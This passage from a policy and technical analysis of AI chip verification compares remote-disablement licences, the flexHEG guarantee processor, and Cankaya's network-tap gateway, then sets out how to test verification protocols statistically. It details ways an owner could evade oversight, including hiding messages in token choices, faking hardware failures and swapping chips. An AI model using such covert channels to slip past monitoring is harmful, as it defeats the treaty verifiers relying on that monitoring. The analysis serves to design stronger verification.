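The risk to honest owners is harder to dismiss. Suppose each security block has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, and a chip needs all 10,000 of its blocks to work. About 1% of chips would then fail every year, or 100 at a site with 10,000 chips. Petrie replies that chip designers already manage similar risks with many other components. They could, for example, let a chip work around a few dead blocks, though an attacker would then have fewer blocks to defeat. A network failure could also stop licence renewals. Licences lasting several days would give owners time to obtain new ones by satellite or on a storage device. Losing every copy of the regulator's signing key would permanently disable all the chips, so the design calls for backups in several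 countries or regions.

Nvidia objects to the whole idea. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, argues that a built-in off-switch would help hackers and destroy trust in American technology. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government encryption device with a built-in way for officials to read messages, in which researchers found serious flaws. It also compares an off-switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

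CNAS had argued the year before that chips can be governed without secret monitoring or back doors. Buyers would know about an operating licence and could read its terms, much as with licensed software. Embedded off-switches also have no "off" command for a hacker to send. This addresses the charge of secrecy well but the parking-brake comparison less well, because the licence issuer can still disable the chips by refusing to renew their licences.

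Sharing that power among several governments helps less than it seems to. If a licence needs signatures from k of n governments, any n − k + 1 of them can block it. Three governments acting together could therefore shut down a rival's chips if three of five signatures were required, and any one government could do so if all five were required. Requiring only one signature would prevent such shutdowns but would also let any government license its own forbidden project. The best choice depends on whether members fear cheating or coercion more. Ansari expects many states to find remote disablement unacceptable if only a few parties control it, and sees shared control as one possible remedy, although nobody has designed it in detail.

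A limit on total computation may also become less useful as developers learn to get better results from less computation. They can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or improve a finished model by giving it more computation when it answers. Regulators can respond by lowering the allowance in the next licence, which they could not do if a fuse set the limit. But a lower allowance would also restrict more harmless work, and regulators could not determine the right threshold from meter readings.

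In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, an export-version chip, contained a back door, after the United States lifted restrictions on the chip, as PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* reported. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, the regulator demanded documentation of the alleged back door, and Nvidia denied that one existed.

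Nvidia cannot easily prove its denial, because inspectors cannot yet examine a whole accelerator closely enough to rule out a hidden circuit. Supporters of flexHEG reply that its guarantee processor would be open to inspection and that every buyer would know what it could do. That would help, but a suspicious buyer would still have to trust the accelerator beside that processor.

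## Verification when neither side trusts the other's equipment

Two rival states checking each other's chips would face a harder version of the problem between Nvidia and its Chinese customers. If American inspectors bring their own test instrument into a Chinese data centre, they may worry that the chips will return false results, or that somebody has altered the instrument so that every chip passes. The owner may worry that the instrument will copy a model's weights, customers' data or details of a chip's design. Using the owner's instrument instead would ease the owner's worry, but would give the inspectors even less reason to believe the result.

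### Authentication and certification

Nuclear arms control specialists have faced the same problem for decades and treat it as two tasks. Authentication gives inspectors confidence that a reading reflects the true state of the item. Certification gives the host (the party under inspection) confidence that the equipment is safe to use and will not reveal secrets. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, reduces both to the requirement that the equipment do what the parties agreed and nothing more.

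Confirming that equipment does only what it is meant to do is much harder than confirming that it works. Performance tests will not find a "hidden switch" that makes equipment behave correctly during tests and falsify results in real use, a risk Tolk (2007) warns of in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*.

Under Brotz's rule, whoever last had sole control of a device counts as its provider, even if the device is an ordinary commercial product. An American test device left overnight in a Chinese data centre without a guard or a reliable seal would therefore count as Chinese equipment.

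New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons until February 2026, gave the host most of the control over inspection equipment. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes the procedure. Inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it, with an inspector present, and kept it in a host-controlled building between uses. This arrangement was tolerable because the treaty allowed only very limited measurements. Measuring warheads directly, or measuring a running AI chip, would require stricter authentication.

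Each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private. To resolve this conflict, *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) suggests that the two sides design the instrument together and that the host certify several identical copies. The inspectors would then pick one at random to use and at least one other to take home and dismantle.

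Suppose there are ten copies, of which the host has rigged r, and the inspectors take one home. The host succeeds if the copy in use is rigged and the one taken home is clean, which has a probability of

(r/10) × (10 − r)/9.

The host does best by rigging five copies, which gives a 28% chance of success. If the inspectors take three copies home, the host's best chance falls to 13%. These figures assume that dismantling a rigged copy always exposes the change, which is plausible for a simple circuit but not for an advanced chip.

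A regime could use this procedure for the test servers in which inspectors measure accelerators, but it would not make the accelerators trustworthy. MacArthur and colleagues rule out "black boxes", parts of the instrument that one side does not fully understand, which would exclude every current accelerator. The verifier should therefore treat the accelerator as the object under inspection and never as part of the instrument. Attestation breaks this rule because it relies on the chip to measure itself.

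### Information barriers

An information barrier lets an instrument take a secret measurement but show the inspectors only a harmless result, often just pass or fail. The parties have to agree on what counts as a pass, and there are two main ways to define one.

The older approach is to check attributes, a few properties that define the item. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) gives a warhead's total plutonium and the ratio of two plutonium isotopes as examples. The instrument compares each attribute with an agreed threshold. The other approach is to compare the item with a template, an object that both sides already accept as genuine.

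Attribute measurements can be used to check a chip's configuration and operating limits. An instrument might count the enabled compute units or measure link bandwidth, then show only whether each figure is within the cap. Template comparison is better suited to checking the chip's identity, since a microscope system could compare a sampled die with a reference chip and report only whether they match, without showing anyone the layout. A chip maker that refused to hand over its design file might accept this kind of comparison.

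A template is useful only if it is genuine. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking one from a randomly chosen deployed missile during a surprise visit, since a country that relies on its missiles for deterrence will have put real warheads on them. Inspectors could similarly pull a reference chip from a rack in use, but this is weaker evidence than it is for a warhead, because an accelerator with a hidden function can still do all its owner's work, while a fake warhead is useless to its owner. For chips on general sale, Tolk's "blind buys" would be better, with inspectors buying anonymously so that the seller could not set aside altered units for them. The template would still include any flaw built into every unit.

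Information barriers make certification easier and authentication harder, as Brotz, Polack and colleagues note in *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control*. A barrier that keeps secrets from the inspectors also hides the evidence they would use to check the result, so they have to trust the barrier, which is hard to inspect if it is full of modern electronics.

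One response is to build the information barrier without digital chips. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes one made from about 500 simple parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to check by X-ray or by taking it apart. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies, and faster neutrons reach the detector sooner. The circuit therefore counts only neutrons that arrive within agreed time windows, and shows the total on a row of lights. The raw signal passes through only 15 parts. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam prevents inspectors from working out the warhead's design from the totals. The foil affects the template and the candidate equally, so inspectors can still compare them.

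The instrument distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. This is an advance, but Kowitt and colleagues accept that somebody could tamper with simple parts too, and they have not yet dealt with the detector, power supply or cables. A device built from 500 parts also could not do much to check a chip. Even Caliptra, the compact root of trust, has well over a million logic gates. Two groups of researchers disagree about whether rivals could ever jointly trust something that complex.

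### The case for a shared security processor

The designers of flexHEG, the proposed system that seals a guarantee processor in with each accelerator, believe that they could. Their argument, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, has four main premises:

1. Rivals need a neutral party that can examine sensitive work and report only whether it complies. No institution has that much trust from all the major powers, but a device might earn it.
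2. The device can be far simpler than the accelerator and contain no trade secrets, so its designers can publish everything.
3. States can confirm that the finished devices match the published design.
4. An enclosure can stop later tampering, or at least reveal it.

If all four are true, the accelerator can remain a black box.

The second premise is reasonable, although publishing a design does not prove that it is safe. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that experts from rival states either justify every design choice to one another or design the processor together from the start.

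The third premise requires close control of the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, staff from each bloc, and random allocation of finished chips to test centres and customers. Inspectors would also test about one device in 1,000 thoroughly and image some or all of those. If somebody slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, testing that share would catch at least one of them with a probability of

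1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

For 100 altered chips, the figure is only 10%. Both figures assume that the tests always detect an altered chip, and the earlier experiments with lookalike cells and doping give good reason to doubt that.

Petrie and Aarne suggest two solutions. Designers could use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user sets after manufacture. Its repetitive structure may make it easier to inspect, and a saboteur at the factory would not know which part of the chip would perform each function. Alternatively, each device could contain processors from several manufacturers and compare their outputs. If one of three processors were faulty, the device could use the output on which the other two agree.

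The fourth premise is the least certain, because even the best current enclosures might not withstand an attack by a state. Aarne and Petrie therefore keep random inspections in their plan. The 2025 overview also acknowledges that early versions would not be entirely trustworthy, since nobody would have supervised the chips' production.

### The case against trusting any shared chip

Cankaya, in his MIRI working paper, recommends that researchers strongly de-prioritise processors meant to earn the trust of two rival states. His premises are different:

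1. The owner and the verifier may both be states with the best hacking abilities in the world, each helped by its own companies.
2. Neither can prove that a complex chip made by the other contains nothing hidden.
3. Each can trust simple devices that it has designed and made itself.
4. Both can inspect optical parts that contain no logic.
5. Guards and inspectors can control who touches the equipment and how it is wired.

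He concludes from these that a treaty should use separate devices, each trusted by one side, that check each other's outputs. The optical parts between the devices are the only ones both sides need to trust.

The second premise has the most evidence. Besides the changes to silicon that microscopes can miss, Cankaya points to nuclear verification, where researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust. He says they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

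Cankaya's third premise is more doubtful than it looks. He counts any chip made outside the relying party's own country as untrusted, but most countries make few chips or none and would have to rely on an ally's devices. Even a state with its own factories would need a fairly complex processor to turn light from a fibre into bits, and he says securing the supply chain for such processors takes years. This fits poorly with his aim of deploying the system within weeks or months.

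### How the devices check each other

Cankaya's system monitors the cables that connect a group of servers to the outside world.

1. The verifier's device, called a network tap, reads all the traffic on a cable, computes hashes of it and sends the verifier only the hashes.
2. A splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the owner an identical copy of the tap's output. The owner computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and would notice anything extra.
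3. The tap could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light. The owner therefore converts the light to an electrical signal and back again, sending it on at a different time. Another splitter returns a copy to the tap, which checks that the owner has not changed the hashes.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the data behind them in a guarded room at its own site. The request enters over a one-way link, with a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other.
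5. Three sets of computers in the room, trusted by the owner, the verifier and a third party respectively, check the data against the hashes and rerun the computation. A result leaves the room only if all three agree, and both sides see exactly what leaves.

Rerunning a large model takes powerful accelerators, which neither side fully trusts. In Cankaya's solution, a small trusted computer gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds the output the owner claimed. The accelerator then cannot copy that output, so the surest way to match it is to do the calculation.

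With this arrangement, the verifier no longer needs to know whether a chip's key has leaked, which firmware it runs or whether it contains hidden circuits. If the chip sends out something other than the declared work, the traffic will not match the rerun. The owner still has to state the chip's model, because different chip models round numbers differently. A false statement would often cause a mismatch.

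The verifier still has to know how many chips are behind the tap, roughly how much computation they can do, and that no other cable leads out. The system also cannot tell one chip from another of the same model. It could help enforce a treaty on how AI chips are used, but it would be of little use to an export authority looking for 500 missing chips.

### A gateway for the whole data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, an Oxford paper by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), develops the tap into a design for a gateway at the edge of a data centre. Hashing alone does not stop an owner from hiding messages in the traffic. For example, some numbers in each network packet's header are meant to be random, and an owner could replace them with a coded message.

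The gateway overwrites those fields with numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a secret random number, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them bit by bit. If either number is truly random, so is the result. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.

Some information would still get out. A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens and often picks among several plausible ones at random. Rerunning the model does not reproduce its numbers perfectly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden message could flow at

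200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second.

The table below compares this worst case with two slower leaks. The first two rates come from the Oxford paper. The last is an illustrative limit for leaks through radio signals and power lines, which Cankaya thinks are much easier to hold below kilobits a second than to stop altogether.

| Way out | Rate | Data in a day | Time to send a one-terabyte model |
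|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens | 40 megabits a second | 432 gigabytes | 2.3 days |
| Faked hardware failures | about 1 kilobit a day | about 125 bytes | about 22 million years |
| Radio or power lines | 1 kilobit a second | 10.8 megabytes | about 250 years |

The leak through tokens would defeat the purpose of the gateway, so the design depends on making reruns more exact. Cankaya expects this to be possible if owners record details such as software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. He has exactly simulated the rounding for a model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

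Nobody has built the complete gateway. The team's software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built the part that cleans packet headers, and it runs at 100 gigabits a second, so the gap is probably an engineering problem. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small group of engineers.

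### Where each proposal is most likely to fail

FlexHEG would be hardest to secure against a state that makes its own guarantee processors and keeps them for years. The state's engineers could alter the doping in a few transistors, or practise opening enclosures without leaving a trace. Because every device follows one standard design, a method that worked on one might work on many.

Aarne and Petrie's best answer is to put a processor from each bloc in every device and require their outputs to match. A hidden flaw in one processor would then be of little use without a matching flaw in the other. Nuclear researchers have tried a similar way of splitting responsibility for equipment. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a barrier in which the host supplies the hardware that handles secret data, the inspectors supply its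 firmware, and each side reads the result on its own equipment.

But the circuit that compares the two processors' outputs still needs an enclosure that both blocs trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. If a mismatch locks the accelerator, either bloc could shut down the other's chips by deliberately making its own processor give a different output. In Cankaya's guarded room, a mismatch delays a report but leaves the owner's chips running.

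If flexHEG includes rival processors, it is more like Cankaya's proposal than their premises suggest, because both compare the outputs of devices that different parties trust. FlexHEG does this inside a sealed package that stays with the owner, while Cankaya does it in a guarded room with cables that people can inspect. Cankaya's approach seems safer against a state, provided that the state admits the guards. FlexHEG could work without guards, and it could stop a forbidden computation instead of only detecting it.

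Cankaya's system would have the most trouble catching secret work that produces a short result. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out a large model would take centuries, but the same rate allows 10.8 megabytes a day, enough for well over a million words. An owner could secretly use an approved model to look for weaknesses in a rival's computer networks and send out only the findings. The Oxford design does not limit hidden messages going into the data centre, so the owner could also send in new instructions. To catch this, the verifier would have to account for the chips' time as well as their traffic, for example by comparing the work the chips could have done with the work confirmed by the reruns.

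A hash mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on an investigation that would determine whether a mismatch was an error or malicious, but he has not designed one. The equipment in the guarded room could also leak secrets to the verifier. The verifier's computer can reveal one bit each time by deliberately failing or not failing, so the parties would have to agree on how many failures to allow.

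### What evidence would decide between them

Experiments can partly resolve the dispute over silicon. One state's engineers could make a batch of compact security processors, alter some of them however they chose, including by changing the doping, and give the batch to a rival's laboratory. If the laboratory found nearly all the altered chips at a reasonable cost, Cankaya's second premise would be too pessimistic for small chips. If it missed many, publishing the design and sampling the output would not be enough, and flexHEG would have to rely on rival processors checking each other.

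The enclosure needs a separate test, because even a perfect processor is no use if its owner can get inside the enclosure unnoticed. The most informative figure would be the cost per device for a well-funded team to extract a key without leaving traces inspectors can find. A cost of a few hundred dollars would rule out flexHEG for treaties, while a cost well above the price of the accelerator would make cheating on thousands of chips unattractive.

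Testers of Cankaya's system should measure how many bits a second a skilled team can get out of a guarded data centre by any route without being noticed. The parties would then have to decide how high a rate to accept. A kilobit a second could be tolerable under a treaty that limits only the training of large models, but probably not under one that bans certain uses of existing models.

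## Testing a protocol before a regime relies on it

The experiments that would help decide between flexHEG and Cankaya's system measure how hard each is to defeat, but not how often either would wrongly flag an honest owner. A regime needs both figures before it acts on a result. For location checks, CSET recommends that US regulators let companies choose their methods at first and consider mandating one only after a testing period. Regulators will learn little from that period unless someone decides beforehand what counts as a pass.

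A full programme would go roughly from the cheapest test to the most expensive, so that a protocol with an obvious flaw fails early.

| Test | What it can reveal that the earlier ones cannot |
|---|---|
| Written claim and adversary | Whether the designers had this opponent in mind at all |
| Trials on honest chips | How often correct chips fail |
| Blind trials with planted errors | How often known kinds of wrong chip, firmware or limit pass |
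| Trials by a hostile team | New ways to cheat, and what they cost |
| Trials across temperature, age, repairs and updates | Errors that appear only outside the laboratory's usual conditions |
| Pilot in a working data centre | Rare false alarms, and the burden on technicians |
| Joint acceptance | Whether each side would act on a result from equipment the other has handled |

### Writing down the claim

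The designers should state the guarantee, the adversary and the error rates they expect. For example, they might claim that an owner who controls the server's software and has $1 million, but can't open the chip's package, will get a substituted H200 past the check less than 1% of the time. They might add that the check will fail a correct H200 less than once in 10,000 attempts. Testers should set the pass threshold before they see any data, because it is easy to find a threshold that separates chips they have already measured.

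Checking a protocol's stated assumptions takes almost no effort and can rule it out immediately. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* guarantees its result only if the host computer cooperates, so a regime that suspects the owner can reject that version without testing any chips. Likewise, the makers of the processors that TEE.fail defeated had never claimed that their products would resist an owner with physical access.

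### How many honest chips are enough

Suppose a check wrongly fails a correct chip with probability p. The chance of getting through n independent trials without a false alarm is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 300 trials produce no false alarms, they support a claim that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%, and 30,000 such trials support a claim of at most 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a regime that checked 100,000 chips a day would get about ten false alarms a day, or about 3,650 a year.

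Testers should plan for more than 30,000 trials. A single false alarm raises the upper bound on the false-alarm rate to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so supporting the same claim would then take about 47,000 trials. A check with a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a false alarm, while one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 74% chance. Designers should therefore aim for a rate well below the one they intend to promise.

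Repeated tests of one chip do not count as independent trials. Suppose one chip in 50 has an unusual fingerprint that the software always gets wrong. A sample of ten chips has an 82% chance of including none of these. If it includes none, testing each chip 3,000 times would give 30,000 clean results and an apparent upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the error rate, even though the check gets 2% of chips wrong.

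Tee and Happel's trial has this limitation because it used only 24 chips. Their narrowest confidence interval, 98.5 to 100%, is what about 240 independent trials would give. If each chip counts as one trial, the upper bound on the error rate is about 12%. The interval reasonably describes how reliably the software recognises those 24 chips, but it is much weaker evidence of how reliably the software would recognise another chip.

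Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If testers run m tests on each of k chips, and the correlation between results from the same chip is ρ, the tests are worth about

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. For 24 chips tested 20 times each, that is 480 trials if the results are unrelated (ρ = 0), 46 if ρ is 0.5, and 24 if a chip always gives the same result (ρ = 1). In the worst case, then, showing a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 different chips, worth $900 million at $30,000 each. No laboratory will buy that many, so rates this low can only come from data centres that already have the chips.

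### Planting wrong chips, firmware and limits

Testers cannot measure a protocol's false accept rate using only chips that match their declarations. One group has to plant errors, and another has to try to find them without knowing where they are. The Bochum imaging study, in which one team member altered the design files and the rest looked for the changes, is still the best model.

For a whole protocol, the planted set might include older chips labeled as newer ones, genuine chips with swapped serial numbers, outdated firmware with a valid signature, and chips with a speed cap removed. Most items should be correctly declared, so that testers can't score well by flagging everything.

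*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment this year of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme that used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A trial of physical inspections should therefore also include non-working replicas and people with false credentials.

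The results need a separate bound on the false accept rate for each kind of planted item. If testers catch all of 300 planted items, made up of 290 relabelled chips and ten chips with altered firmware, the overall bound is 1%, but the bound for altered firmware alone is 26%. An owner who read the report and wanted to cheat would therefore try altered firmware.

A regime that only wants to deter resellers needs fewer planted items. The smuggler in the earlier example loses money once the chance of detection passes 20%. If the check covers every chip and catches 14 out of 14 planted substitutes, the verifier can be 95% confident that the chance of detection is above 20%, at least for substitutes of the kind planted.

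### Hiring a hostile team

Unlike a planted error, an owner who fails once can change the method and try again. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But those tests used data from cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an owner who disguises the work, so the 95% figure is still of little use to a regime.

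Tee and Happel's proposal to combine fingerprints with location checks has a possible weakness that tests in which nobody cheats would not reveal. If an owner could do the 2.9-second fingerprint computation 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would hide more than 4,000 kilometres of extra distance to the chip.

The sponsor should state the team's access, time and budget in advance. Access could mean control of the server's software, permission to open the server, permission to open the chip, or the maker's confidential documents. The team also needs its own copies of the equipment because a real attacker, as Cankaya points out, can rehearse on replicas in secret and use only methods that have proved reliable.

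The result of a hostile trial is more naturally expressed as the cost of an attack than as a probability. Maarten Bron of the security company Riscure told Semiconductor Engineering about a method, devised for smart cards, that scores the cost of finding an attack separately from the cost of repeating it. Suppose a team spends $2 million finding a way to pass a false chip and $200 each time it does so. Passing ten chips would cost about $200,000 per chip, while passing 10,000 would cost $400 per chip. A smuggler who makes $15,000 per chip would break even after about 135 chips. Published results should give these costs, the access the team needed and the guarantee that failed, but not the method of attack.

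If the team finds no attack, the 3/n rule does not apply, because attacks are not random draws from a known population. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida told Semiconductor Engineering, "We can model a defect, but it's extremely hard to model an intent." A clean result shows only that this team failed to find an attack with this budget, but it is still useful, especially if a second team with different skills also fails.

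### Heat, age, repairs and updates

Testing across operating conditions should wait until the hostile team has finished, because fixing what it finds may change the protocol and make earlier measurements worthless. Alpay and Başaran's L40 results show why such tests are needed, since software trained on the idle chip failed once the chip was busy.

Testing chips at four temperatures, with three workloads and five driver versions, before and after a memory repair, makes 120 combinations. To show an error rate below 1% in each combination, testers would need error-free results from about 300 chips, though they could use the same 300 throughout. With a test as short as Tee and Happel's, measuring each chip would take only about six minutes in total. Most of the cost would come from buying $9 million of chips and heating, repairing and updating them.

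The effect of age is harder to test. Testers can't learn how fingerprints drift by measuring five-year-old chips, because nobody enrolled those chips when they were new. Running chips at high temperature and voltage speeds up wear, but testers then have to assume that it wears chips in the same way as ordinary use. A regime that expects to rely on fingerprints in 2031 should have somebody enrolling chips now.

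### The pilot and joint acceptance

A pilot in a working data centre tests the protocol under congested networks, hurried technicians and failing parts. With 30,000 chips, it could also reveal false alarms too rare for a laboratory to find. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, though only the newer ones support attestation. If the company published how often correct chips fail attestation, regulators would have a much larger sample than any laboratory could assemble. Organisers should keep planting errors during the pilot, since inspectors who see only correct chips for months may stop looking carefully.

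Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export controls could be used to try out methods that an international agreement might use later. This is a sensible way to get experience, but rivals entering an agreement would still need to accept the methods jointly. Each side would choose equipment at random and repeat the tests that matter most to it, and together they would agree on the thresholds and on what happens after a failure.

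A state that discovers a way to defeat the protocol during these trials may keep it secret and sign the agreement anyway. Its signature would show that it was willing to accept the system, but not that it had found no flaws. More testing can't remove this limit of joint acceptance. Independent teams that publish their results can partly remedy it, since they may find the same flaw.

### Combining several checks

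Few regimes would rely on one check. The combined error rates of two checks depend on the rule for failing a chip. Suppose each check has a false accept rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | False accept rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 10% | 1% |
| Fail the chip if either check fails | 1% | 2% |
| Fail the chip only if both checks fail | 19% | 0.01% |

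The second rule suits a verifier who fears a few dangerous substitutions, and the third suits one who must avoid false accusations. A verifier who uses a slower check only on chips that fail a quick one is in effect applying the third rule, so the quick check has to be good at catching fakes.

Multiplying the error rates works only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons. Attestation, a software fingerprint and a timed ping all pass through the owner's server, and an owner who controls it well enough might falsify all three. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the owner has found such a weakness. Under the second rule, the false accept rate is then

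0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%,

about six times what multiplication suggests. Adding a third check with the same weakness only brings it down to 5.1%, and no number of further checks of that kind can bring it below 5%.

False alarms can share a cause too. Under the third rule, 100,000 chips should produce about ten joint false alarms a day. But a driver update that changed both the fingerprints and the attestation measurements could make every updated chip fail both checks on the same day.

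Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", and staff interviews do seem unlikely to fail for the same reason as a sensor. A hostile team should test how independent the technical layers are by looking for one weakness that defeats several of them.

Avellar and Grunewald's random return requests, a method for export controls, would complement a ping well. The regulator names a chip by serial number, and the owner has to send it to a nearby US embassy or similar office within a day or two. A swapped label could fool the staff there, but altered software on the owner's server could not. The burden on owners looks small, since technicians already replace some GPUs because of faults, about 0.45% a year in a study of 1,056 GPUs that Avellar and Grunewald cite.

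### Fault or cheating?

Even a well-tested protocol will produce failures that nobody can immediately explain, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. False alarms give cheats an excuse, but if the verifier treats every bug as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. He cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons programmes as a warning about acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

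Testing helps because it shows how often each kind of fault normally occurs. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found no more than about 30 memory errors of the kind cosmic rays cause per billion hours of a device's operation. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 devices would have about one every two weeks. The studies date from 2011 and 2015, and an accelerator contains dozens of memory dies, so the true figure for a modern fleet could be many times higher. A pilot could measure it, and an owner who blamed cosmic rays for far more failures would then have to explain the difference.

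Tracking failures over time can also reveal substitutions that a single day's count would miss. Suppose a fleet of genuine chips produces ten false alarms a day, and the owner secretly replaces five chips with others that fail every check. Fifteen alarms in one day would not look unusual. Over a month, however, the total would rise from about 300 to about 450, when chance alone would rarely move it by more than 35. The same five serial numbers would also appear among the failures every day.

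The parties should agree before the first alarm on how to follow one up. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings, and Avellar and Grunewald would use remote checks to decide where to send inspectors. Together with an automatic repeat, their suggestions would make a ladder like this:

1. Repeat the check within minutes, using a new challenge. This should clear most network delays and passing errors.
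2. Ask the owner for an explanation, with repair records and driver versions. A standing commission of experts from both sides could handle disputes.
3. Examine the chip by a method that doesn't depend on the owner's server, such as an inspection or a return request.
4. Investigate the whole site, with larger samples and a fresh inventory. The IAEA does something similar at nuclear facilities, although it is slow and expensive.
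5. Allow more intrusive methods than normal, such as letting inspectors see confidential records or code.
6. In extreme cases, require the owner to switch off some or all of the site's chips until the investigation ends.

If repeating the test clears nine in ten alarms, and the owner's records explain nine in ten of the rest, a regime with ten alarms a day would have to examine about 37 chips a year by hand. That is manageable, but only a pilot can show whether those proportions are realistic.

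Every step needs a deadline and a stated consequence for missing it, or an owner could remain at the second step indefinitely. Baker and colleagues also propose partial penalties for findings that stay ambiguous, so that an owner can't build up a large violation from many small ones. These penalties would deter cheating, but they would sometimes punish an honest owner for a fault, and a government might refuse to accept them. A limit on unexplained failures per year, based on the rate measured in the pilot, would probably be easier to accept.

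### FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria

Governments already certify security hardware, and two schemes are relevant to the roots of trust inside chips. FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, which can be chips, devices or software. According to NIST, the US standards institute, it has four levels and covers areas including physical security, firmware, self-tests and the module's life cycle. According to Intertek, a testing company, level 1 requires approved algorithms and production-grade parts, level 2 also requires that tampering leave evidence, level 3 requires resistance to tampering, and level 4 requires the module to detect physical attacks and respond to them.

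The maker hires an accredited laboratory to test the module against published requirements (NIST, 2016). Reviewers from a joint US and Canadian government programme then check the laboratory's report. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the process takes 18 to 30 months and can easily cost more than $200,000.

Modules have spent much of that time waiting for reviewers. Lawlor (2025), in a conference presentation, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and estimated that the programme had about 15 people to handle them. The programme planned to clear the queue by mid-2026. NIST's *Modules in Process List* still had 182 modules on 24 November 2026, although most had changed status within the previous three months, so the wait may now be shorter. The programme had also tried less rigorous reviews. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*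 describes certificates issued after such reviews in 2024, which were valid for two years instead of the usual five.

A chip regime could face the same choice if it certified every firmware release. Owners can't wait 18 months for a security update, so the regime would need a fast review for small changes and enough staff to carry it out.

Common Criteria is an international scheme that covers a wider range of products. The maker writes a document stating which threats the product resists, and a licensed laboratory checks the claim to one of seven levels, which mainly reflect how thoroughly it examined the product. An evaluation commonly takes several months to two years, and a national body then issues the certificate. China is not a member of the arrangement under which countries recognise each other's certificates, so a treaty with China could not simply adopt the scheme.

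Both schemes leave gaps that matter for verifying AI chips. Olivier Thomas of the chip security company Texplained told Semiconductor Engineering that Common Criteria evaluations focus on only some types of attack. He also said that laboratory tests of attacks that open up the chip fall well short of what organised criminals can do. Peter Laackmann of the chip maker Infineon described cryptocurrency wallets that attackers broke by interfering with an ordinary processor, leaving the certified security chip beside it unharmed. TEE.fail exposed a similar gap, because the attack worked without compromising the GPU's own key.

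A certificate for a root of trust would be good evidence about that component, but it wouldn't show that the component is in the declared accelerator, that the accelerator is in the declared building, or that nobody is relaying its answers. None of the 174 modules that NIST displays as in process is from Nvidia or AMD, but either company may already hold certificates.

### What nuclear inspectors do

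The IAEA's practice is closer to what a chip regime would need, because its equipment has to work at sites that a suspect state controls. Before authorising a new seal, camera or detector for routine use, the agency tests it in the laboratory, has outside specialists look for ways to defeat it, and tries it at working nuclear sites. These steps cover most of the programme set out above, but not sites that the state has kept secret. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's clandestine weapons programme partly to its heavy reliance on routine inspections of known facilities.

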